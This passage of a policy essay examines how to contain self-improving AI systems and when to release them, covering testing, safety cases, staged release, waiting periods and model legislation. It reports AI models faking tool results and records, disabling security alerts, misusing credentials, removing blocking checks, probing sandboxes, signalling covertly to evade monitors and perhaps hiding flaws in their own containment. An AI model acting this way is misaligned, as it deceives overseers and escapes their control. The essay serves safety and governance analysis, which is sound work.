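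A model that thinks its environment is simulated may also misbehave more in a test than in ordinary work. Mythos 5 went ahead with its malicious package after convincing itself that the real internet was a simulation. AISI's 29.2 percent could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to what Astra would do outside a simulation.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may not write its suspicion down. OpenAI similarly notes that monitors catch cheating more easily when a model states its intention. A better method is to tell the model in half of the runs that they are tests, say nothing in the other half, and compare its behaviour. A large difference would mean that the model's beliefs about testing affect its behaviour and that a clean result deserves little trust. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have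 recognised every run as a test anyway. Building the tests from records of real work would make that less likely.

When a tester openly asks a model to escape, it matters less whether the model recognizes the test, but the model might hold back. OpenAI uses its strongest models to find flaws in the boundary that will contain them, so it depends on those models to report everything they find. The company could check this by planting some weaknesses and counting how many the models report. A low count would show that the models were careless or dishonest, but a high count would be weaker evidence that they report everything, since a model that wanted to keep a way out would keep quiet about a flaw that nobody had planted.

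### The argument that containment is undecidable

Some computer scientists doubt that any amount of checking could be enough. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base their case on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Their article appeared in a journal in 2021, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence can run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world.
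2. To contain it strictly, one must determine in advance whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
3. The procedure for determining this must work for every program and input, always finish, and always be right.
4. At least one harmful program is possible. Anyone can therefore take a harmless calculation and write a program that first does the calculation and then does the harm.
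5. The combined program is harmful exactly when the calculation eventually finishes. A procedure that could identify every harmful program would therefore also reveal whether any given calculation ever finishes.
6. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every calculation, so the containment procedure cannot exist either.

The logic is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. The same proof applies to spreadsheets that can run macros and to web browsers, which run programs written by strangers. No browser maker can determine in advance what every possible web page will do, so browsers restrict what any page can do.

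The theorem rules out a general decision procedure, meaning one that gives the right answer for every possible program. It does not rule out a cautious procedure that permits only programs it can show to be safe, though such a procedure will refuse some harmless ones. Nor does it prevent people from analysing one particular system or limiting how long a program may run. A program with a time limit always ends, although finding out what it does may take as long as running it.

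More importantly, the second premise describes a different task from containment as developers practise it. Alfonseca and colleagues write that strict containment requires simulating the superintelligence's program, which they consider infeasible in practice as well as in theory. Developers instead put a boundary around the system, which requires no such simulation. For example, a computer with no outside connection can't send an email, whatever it calculates.

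The argument is stronger when research results leave the boundary, because someone then has to judge whether a new training method will cause harm once people use it. No procedure will give the right answer for every possible method. A cautious procedure would rule out most new methods, but finding new methods is the reason for running an AI researcher.

### What formal verification can guarantee

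Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does exactly what its specification requires. A proof covers every possible run, including those no tester thought of, so it can rule out failures that three million clean attempts could miss. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent this, because engineers prove things about one program that they have designed to be provable.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, that keeps programs apart from each other. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. The Linux kernel, which runs most servers, has tens of millions of lines and keeps changing, so nobody could verify it this way.

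A proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions. Klein and colleagues assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly, and their specification did not cover timing. OpenAI's red-team agents signalled to each other through small differences in the timing of shared hardware, so they could have communicated even if a proof like this one were correct. Such a proof would not have helped Anthropic either, whose boundary was open because two companies had misunderstood each other.

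Verifying the AI model itself is much harder. Researchers can prove narrow mathematical properties of small neural networks, but "does not harm people" has no mathematical specification to check against billions of weights. Verification makes more sense for a few small components that the rest of the boundary depends on, such as the program that filters outgoing messages or the one that cuts off the model's output. A developer could keep these simple enough to prove correct and test everything else with red-teaming, staged escapes and drills.

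## What must be shown before a system leaves containment

However strong the boundary is, the developer will eventually want to let the system out, and a containment rule has to say what would justify that. "Until it has been shown safe" can mean four different things:

- The system lacks any capability that could do serious harm.
- The system has such capabilities but reliably behaves well.
- The safeguards in its next setting are good enough for what it could do there.
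- The risk of serious harm is below a stated level.

Suppose a developer has just trained a research agent and wants its staff to use it. When testers ask the agent to break into a well-defended network, it succeeds. In 3,000 ordinary research tasks, it has never done anything unauthorised. The monitoring system caught all 300 staged escapes. Staff would give the agent about 200,000 tasks a year, and the regulator accepts at most one serious incident in a thousand years of such use.

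By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, the agent could still make 200 unauthorised attempts a year, and the monitoring could miss two of them. If one missed attempt in ten did serious harm, there would be 0.2 serious incidents a year, 200 times the risk limit.

| Standard | Verdict on internal research use | Verdict on public release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Stay inside, as it can break into networks | Stay inside |
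| Reliable behaviour | Leave, if the limit is one bad act in 1,000 tasks | Not shown, as testers tried only research tasks |
| Adequate safeguards | Leave, as monitoring works on the company's own systems | Stay inside, as customers may run it where nobody is watching |
| Stated level of risk | Stay inside | Stay inside, as wider use adds risk |

The agent may still be safe despite the result in the last row. Its true failure rate may be tiny, but 3,000 tasks are too few to show that. To close the gap with behaviour tests alone, the developer would need 600,000 clean tasks.

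The capability standard makes little sense for the systems this measure covers, because they are contained for being capable and so would never meet it. Good behaviour is a more realistic standard, but Altman and Brockman of OpenAI doubt that it is enough. InfoCom reports that they think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

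OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mostly uses the safeguards standard. It requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether it has done so. A numerical limit would be harder to interpret loosely, but it would rest on guesses like the "one in ten" above. A sensible rule would judge the safeguards for one named setting at a time and use numbers only for what testers can measure, such as the share of staged escapes that the monitoring catches.

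### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to explain why test results justify a decision, which the results alone do not show. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that the risk is not unacceptable.

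A safety case begins with a claim, for example that staff can use an agent on internal servers for three months at acceptable risk. The evidence might be 3,000 clean test runs. The argument connects the two, perhaps by showing that the tests resemble the work staff will give the agent. A good case also lists reasons the argument might fail, such as the agent having recognised that it was being tested.

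Developers sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues cite a published framework in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. Without a written argument, a reviewer can check whether the tests took place but not whether they were the right tests.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is preparing to examine claims of this kind at OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that it will assess, all about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

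- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are a good starting point for a case for moving a model from training to internal research use. But a model that has never left training has no record of internal use, so its developer would have to substitute research it did inside the boundary. The case also has to cover honest mistakes and the model's influence on its successors. A sketch might look like this:

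| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A review of training tasks in which cheating or probing earned a reward | The review found only the cheating that monitors had flagged |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Red-teaming with obstacles, impossible tasks and tempting permissions | The model recognised the tests |
| The model behaved well in contained research | A record of real research tasks inside the boundary | It had fewer opportunities there than it will have outside |
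| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests on models that researchers have trained to hide a goal | The model can plan without writing the plan down |
| Staff would catch mistakes before they did serious damage | Drills on the internal servers | A mistake could disable the alarm |
| The model's work will not corrupt later models | A record of every change it makes, and repeated experiments | Reviewers understand only part of the code |

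The doubt about alarms comes from a real incident described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications.

### What OpenAI requires at each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

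Several of OpenAI's guidelines would provide evidence for the sketch above. According to The Indian Express, developers should fix training tasks so that models are not rewarded for exploiting flaws in them, and should penalise attempts to hack the test environment. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to write whatever reasoning the grader rewards, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information. OpenAI also wants thresholds that would block a model if it detects too often that it is being tested.

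In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security quotes the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the hold ended on 28 August, ten days after the company announced it.

In November, OpenAI set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. In the review before internal deployment, OpenAI therefore decides whether protections that depend partly on the model's alignment should replace some of the barriers that work even if it is misaligned.

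### Safety cases that start too late

Feakins and colleagues object to the way AI developers use safety cases. In other industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished and then argue that their tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because no plane crashed during testing. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can become "paper safety", documents used to rubber-stamp a decision the company has already made.

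The July incident supports their criticism, because the main model behind it had probed without permission more often as training went on. Anyone writing a safety case from the start of training would have had to explain this trend, whereas a final round of tests might have missed it. OpenAI's new demand for documentation during training partly addresses the criticism.

The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can explain why a turbine blade holds, but nobody can explain in similar detail why certain training tasks produced a trustworthy model. Even a complete training record shows only what the developer tried to teach, which may differ from what the model learned.

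Separate reviews at each stage could also miss problems that develop slowly. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate pretraining safety case on similar grounds, because the steps of development affect each other. A single document updated throughout development would be better, so that whoever reviews internal use can see every warning from training.

### Does conduct inside predict conduct outside?

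Any exit decision based on behaviour assumes that a model which behaves well inside the boundary will also do so outside it. The most obvious problem is that the model may have fewer opportunities to misbehave inside. It can't misuse a colleague's password, for example, if there are no passwords to find. OpenAI therefore gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors change a task, watch what the model does and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data. Some models made up replacement records without telling the user.

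A model is more likely to take an unauthorised action during a longer task, even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unauthorised. The chance of at least one unauthorised action is about 0.2 percent in a test with 20 actions, but 39 percent in a research project with 5,000. An exit test made up of short tasks could make such a model look almost perfect. The real difference may be larger, because obstacles and setbacks build up over a long project, or smaller, if the model corrects itself.

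Models that recognise a test behave differently, and sometimes worse. In a recent OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, thinking about the test instead of the task) obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. A model that takes a warning to be part of a puzzle, for instance, may try to get round it.

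This result is mildly reassuring about these particular models. It also shows that a test's failure rate can't be assumed to hold in real use, since the error can go in either direction. The ranking was more reliable, as models that did well in the test also tended to do well in real use. Tests may therefore be more useful for comparing a new model with an older one that staff know well than for establishing that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks. But an exit rule that required only "no worse than the last model" would also need a fixed minimum. Otherwise, small declines, each within the margin of error, could add up over several generations.

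OpenAI also tries to make tests more like real work. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another AI model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and records of what the tools did. This imitation is the weak point, because one inconsistent response can reveal to the new model that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

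A model's written reasoning might show whether it behaves well for good reasons or only because it thinks someone is watching. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable. If that continues, this evidence will be weakest for the most capable models, where it is needed most. An exit condition should therefore test whether the model's reasoning is readable. For example, the developer could give the model tasks that include a forbidden hint and, in cases where it is known to have used the hint, count how often its reasoning says so. A model that fails might still behave well, but its developer would have less evidence of that.

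Together, these problems limit how far a developer can extrapolate from a system's behavior in containment. Good behavior there is reasonable evidence of how the system will behave on similar tasks with slightly wider access, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave during months of unsupervised work on the open internet.

### When the answer was no: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

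The decision is good evidence that an exit review can end in a refusal, even when a planned release is at stake. The reported reason was the model's behaviour. A dangerous capability alone would not have led to the refusal, since OpenAI had already begun releasing an earlier Astra model with critical cyber capabilities, with restrictions on their use.

But the refusal concerned public release, the last of OpenAI's three stages. A model that fails that review can still write training code for its developer, and if it helped to build its replacement, refusing to release it would do little to limit self-improvement. OpenAI has since published system cards (documents that report a model's test results) for GPT-6.2. They cover whether agents bypass explicit denials or attack infrastructure outside their task, which is close to the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

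Anthropic also treats internal use as potentially unsafe. It has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

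### Leaving by steps

If evidence extends only a little way beyond the setting it came from, a system should leave a little at a time. For the research agent above, the steps could be:

1. The agent does research inside the boundary, and people review everything that comes out.
2. A small group of employees uses it on copies of company files.
3. More employees use it on live internal systems, still without internet access.
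4. It gets access to approved websites.
5. Vetted customers use it, and later the public.

Each step would produce evidence for the next. If 50 employees each gave the agent 20 tasks a day, it would get 10,000 tasks in ten working days. If monitoring found no unauthorised attempts, the upper bound on their rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.03 percent. The agent would also have less reason to mistake these tasks for tests, because they would be real. However, monitoring can miss attempts, and OpenAI points out that its own researchers' work may not resemble what other users do. When the safeguards block an action, they also prevent anyone from learning what the model would have done next.

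The rule also needs conditions for returning an agent to an earlier step. For example, an unauthorised attempt at the third step could automatically return the agent to the first until the developer had explained what happened and repeated the relevant tests. A developer that trained the model further would have to show that the old evidence still applied.

Some steps can't be undone. A developer can take away an agent's internet access, but it can't recall published weights or withdraw a research method that others have learned. Irreversible steps need stronger evidence than a two-week trial with employees. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations but not to the public, according to Freedom Bunker.

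### When a model may work on its successors

The rule should require a separate permission for helping to build the next model, even for a system that has already left containment and has access to the internet. When an agent answers customers' questions, it can do harm that people notice within minutes, but if it introduces an error into training code, the harm may appear months later, in another model.

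OpenAI wrote in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI also said that the decision to go ahead should depend on people's ability to keep control and on "informed democratic choices". This principle can't serve as a test because it doesn't specify what evidence would show that a system is safe.

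Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the capability limits at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become a much better researcher without reaching the next limit. Perplexity may help track progress in pretraining, but it is a poor basis for deciding when a model may work on its successors.

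### What a waiting period can do

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would require a wait before a new model helps build the next one, to give human researchers time to study it. He regards Anthropic's 14-day rule as a first step and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's exemption for safety work applies only to models it has confirmed are safe to use internally. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

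If training were instant and nothing else caused delays, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations of models a year. The table also shows what would happen if training took 90 days, and how much models would improve in a year of instant training if each generation were 10 percent better than the last.

| Wait | Generations a year, instant training | Generations a year, 90 days of training | Yearly improvement, instant training |
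|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 3.5 | 12-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.4 | 1.8-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5-fold |

If each generation takes 90 days to train, about four generations a year are possible without any wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference to that number, but a 90-day wait would halve it. Waiting matters most when training becomes very fast, which is the situation Amodei fears.

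The limit restricts the number of generations but not the size of each improvement. A developer could save up its ideas during the wait and put them all into the next model, while its older models kept doing research. The proposed law would cover only models with substantially greater capabilities, so a developer might also try to avoid the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

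A more basic objection is that waiting doesn't show that a model is safe, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous on day 15 if nobody has examined it. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), would let developers resume paused work only after they had met certain safety thresholds. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would also use its thresholds for automated research instead of a fixed delay. Crossing a threshold would give companies an incentive to move resources from that research to safety work or new applications.

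Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which counts as exempt safety work. Other critics consider the approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to explain why he believes Anthropic can build such AI safely.

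Amodei can reply that the waiting period is only part of his proposal. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also wants to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities. The Straits Times reports that he thinks even a limited delay is useful, because it stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. A model also can't shorten a fixed wait by behaving well when it thinks someone is watching, whereas it could pass a test that way.

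The value of a waiting period depends on what people do during it. Suppose a harmful behavior occurs once in 100,000 tasks and testers run 5,000 independent tasks a day. They would have about a 50 percent chance of seeing it within 14 days, 95 percent within 60 and 99 percent within 90. In this example, the longer waits that Amodei wants from Congress would be much more likely to reveal the behavior than the one Anthropic has adopted.

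Even 90 days may be too short for a thorough review by outsiders. METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress took 78 days, and Apollo plans to spend four months at OpenAI with a team of six. Both projects are broader than clearing a single model, so a routine review could be faster. Still, elapsed time alone should not be enough to end containment. The rule could keep the model away from work on its successors until its safety case has passed review, with a minimum wait of 60 days.

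## How the requirement could be written into guidance and law

As of December 2026, none of the main laws, bills and accords on frontier AI requires a developer to keep a self-improving system inside a closed training environment. Several come close enough that a legislator could add this requirement to them.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Training and internal use | Containment | After a failure |
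|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Covers training and deployment | Models should not access systems in unintended ways | The company's own team and board see to repairs |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | No, covers the weeks before public release | No | No penalty |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Political statement | Mainly testing before deployment | No | Shared incident reports |
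| OpenAI's international standards | Proposal | Covers automated AI research | No, but human oversight | Each government decides |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Covers development | Yes, sandboxes around models | Incident reports; fines under the AI Act if the developer also breaks the Act |
| EU AI Act | In force | Partly | Only as cybersecurity | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
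| California's SB 53 | In force | Covers internal use | Only as a risk that models get round oversight | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Covers internal use | Only as loss of control | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Through disclosure of safety procedures | No | Incident reports |
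| California's SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Depends on private certifiers | Lists model autonomy and exfiltration as risks | Loss of the certificate and its legal benefits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Unclear | No, requires an off switch | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

### The voluntary instruments

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Each company will ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord's wording gives a fair description of a containment breach. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check the controls.

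But the accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it names no common auditor or test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). One company could have its strongest model attack its boundary while another only reviewed its paperwork, and both could claim to have met their commitments. The signatories do accept that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

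Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, covers the period just before release. Developers can volunteer to give federal evaluators up to 30 days of access, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House cut this after industry pushback. The criteria for choosing which models to review are classified, so a developer can cross the threshold without knowing where it is. A group of advocates objected to this secrecy in September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secret criteria would not work for a containment requirement, because a developer has to know before training starts whether it needs to build a boundary.

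The heads of state who signed the call for control that month also concentrated on testing before deployment. Their statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement's proposal most relevant to containment is an international institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold, which could happen during training. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that governments and AI companies met in Paris in November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

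OpenAI's proposal is narrower and more technical. InfoCom reports that the proposal calls for common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. National governments would decide whether to write any of this into law.

### What the binding laws leave out

The EU AI Act exempts research and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. But it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks that stem from developing them. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff ever use.

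The EU's code of practice comes closest to a containment rule of all the instruments in the table. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its security measures include sandboxes around models, meant to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. Signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

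In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover large-scale risks from internal use, as Hyperdimensional notes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks, but mostly lets the developer decide what the framework contains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". OpenAI calls its risk levels for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It can approve a model for further development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

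SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also too narrow to cover many containment failures. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, such as a billion dollars of damage. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it because the agents faked tool results, but the company could plausibly have argued that it had no duty to do so.

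The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced after that attack, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous system. According to AI Central, it applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost over $100 million. Read literally, the revenue threshold might exclude a model in training, which earns nothing yet. The bill would also make developers keep weights and records for investigators, and a containment law should include the same requirement regardless of what happens to the rest of the bill.

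For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of revenue, and the EU's 3 percent equals about 11 days. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day would take about 15 percent of the company's daily revenue. A $1 million fine is trivial compared with a six-week delay in training, although lawsuits and bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine.

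Some critics think new law is unnecessary. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US could already hold developers to account under European legislation and laws against hacking. He thinks billion-euro fines or prison sentences for executives would soon end irresponsible behaviour, whereas a treaty would take years. He is probably right about the treaty, but hacking offences usually require intent. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at Anthropic meant to break into three organisations when the company believed its models were offline.

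### Means, results or plans

A legislator can write a containment duty in three forms. The law can prescribe the means, for instance by banning live internet access during training. It can prescribe a result, such as a maximum escape rate or detection time. Or it can require the developer to write a plan and follow it.

If a rule specifies the means of containment, a small company knows exactly what to build, and a regulator can catch a violation before anything goes wrong. But developers will tend to neglect whatever the rule leaves out. OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be offline in July, but they got out through an internal service. A ban on internet access would have added little to the company's own policy unless it also covered such services. The ban would also need exceptions from the start for some tests of hacking ability.

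A rule that prescribes a result lets the developer choose the technology. If stored web pages are useless for training, the developer can try something else, as long as the boundary still passes the test. But the developer might prepare for the test and neglect everything outside it. It might test against a weak attacker, or fix only the flaws that testers found and leave similar ones in place. It would also have little reason to look for errors in a successor's training code, since escape tests don't measure those. Any required escape rate has to be realistic too, because proving fewer than one escape in a million episodes would take more attempts than most developers could afford to run.

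SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on plans. Dean Ball defends this approach in Hyperdimensional because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, and he expects engineers to work them out before officials do. A plan can also change as soon as the technology does.

However, holding companies to their own plans encourages them to write vague ones. A company that promises to stop every run within 35 seconds is in violation if one takes 40, while a promise of "appropriate" isolation is hard to break. Ball complains that neither state law provides a way to check whether developers follow their plans. When OpenAI released its first model after SB 53 took effect, people argued online about whether the company had complied.

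A plan is the best basis for regulating technology that changes this fast, but some requirements should be fixed. The statute could require every plan to state measurable results, with minimum values that an agency can update as attackers improve. It should prescribe specific methods only where the right method is unlikely to change. For example, before starting a run that is meant to be offline, developers should try to reach the internet from the agent's machine, and no agent should be able to edit its own logs. More detailed technical advice belongs in guidance, which an agency can revise much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

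### Guidelines that bind through money

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms and didn't know whether the results would be dangerous. They held off on some experiments and discussed safeguards at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that assigned experiments to four levels of physical containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to work in specially sealed facilities. The guidelines also used biological containment, meaning weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

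The guidelines are not a law, but an institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research has to follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects. NIH can suspend or end the funding of an institution that doesn't comply. Each institution has a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. NIH relaxed many of the requirements as experience accumulated and the feared accidents didn't happen.

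AI regulators could borrow the idea of levels. A coding assistant might need only ordinary sandboxing, an agent that does research for days would need an offline environment, and a system with permission to train its successor would need the strictest isolation available. Each level would specify a set of controls, so the developer wouldn't have to argue about each control separately. The developer could move a system down a level as evidence accumulated.

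Governments have much less leverage through funding over AI, because private investors and customers pay for frontier models. Governments could put containment terms into their purchasing contracts, but a large AI company can give up a contract more easily than a university can give up its research grants. Funding conditions did not reach all biology research either. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules binding on everyone doing recombinant DNA research there, whoever paid for it.

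The other differences are more serious. An AI model may look for weaknesses in its containment, which bacteria don't do. A biologist can usually assign an experiment to a level beforehand, but a model may become much more capable during a single training run and need a higher level than the one it started at. And NIH could relax its rules because experience had been reassuring, whereas experience with AI agents in 2026 was not.

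### Testing the building before the accident

Nuclear regulation is a precedent for prescribing a result. Most power reactors sit inside a containment building, which should hold radioactive gas if the reactor fails. US rules require operators to test how much the building leaks by pumping in air until the pressure matches that of the worst accident the building is designed for, and then measuring the loss. A typical limit is 0.1 percent of the air per day, or 200 kilograms if the building holds 200 tonnes during the test.

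Operators also test airlocks, seals and valves separately. Since 1995 they have been able to choose either a fixed timetable or a performance-based one. Under the performance-based timetable, a plant with good results can wait longer before testing the whole building again.

Some of this would carry over well to AI. Testing at accident pressure resembles OpenAI's decision to start its attacking agents outside the sandbox, with full control of the host machine. Reactor operators also distinguish the leakage they find before repairs from what remains afterwards. A containment rule should require both figures, because the figure after repairs shows whether training may start and the figure before repairs shows how well the developer had been protecting people until then.

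But a reactor building leaks according to physical laws that don't change, while an AI agent might learn where its containment is weak. The harm from a reactor leak also depends roughly on how much gas escapes, so a limit of 0.1 percent makes sense. An AI agent may need to send only one command to start an attack, so there is no obvious equivalent of a harmlessly small leak.

Allowing longer intervals between tests after good results would be a particularly bad practice to copy, because tests should be scheduled around the arrival of more capable models rather than by the calendar.

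### A model clause

The draft below combines a plan with a few fixed requirements. Its advisory version could go into government guidance or an industry code, and its binding version into a statute.

| Element | Advisory version | Binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers should apply this clause to any AI system that can take several steps in building an AI model before a person has to approve the next one. | A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, or a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must apply this clause to every such system. Approval counts only if the person has reviewed the work. |
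| Boundary | The developer should keep the system offline and list every remaining outside connection. | The developer must keep the system, and every model it helps to train, inside a boundary without live internet access. It must give the agency a plan that lists and justifies every remaining connection. |
| Test | The developer should attack the boundary before training and whenever a stronger model becomes available. | An approved assessor must attack the boundary at those times, with full knowledge of the defences and a budget that the agency sets. Training may begin or continue only if the latest round finds no complete route out. |
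| Exit condition | The developer should write a safety case for each wider setting. | The system may enter a wider setting only after an independent reviewer accepts the safety case for that setting. Work on a successor requires separate acceptance and a wait of at least 60 days. |
| Reporting | The developer should report breaches promptly, including those that harm nobody. | The developer must stop the run as soon as it detects a breach, and report within 72 hours. This includes breaches of internal limits. |
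| Sanction | The agency publishes a list of developers that follow the clause, along with the reasons others give for departing from it. | The agency may fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for an unlawful run, a false report or a late one. A breach that the developer stops and reports on time is not itself an offence. |

The last sentence of the binding version will probably be the most controversial. Someone whose server an agent has attacked may find it outrageous that the developer pays no fine. But if every breach led to a fine, developers would have a reason not to look for breaches, and the public would hear about fewer of them. The victim could still sue for damages.

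The draft clause would not shield developers that follow it from liability, because passing a test against known attackers is weak evidence that containment would withstand the next attack. Brakel also insists that governments must not build a liability shield for AI companies. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). SB 813, as introduced, took a different approach and would have given developers a legal defence against some claims if a private body had certified their model. A shield might persuade more developers to accept the rule, but it would also weaken their reason to do more than the minimum.

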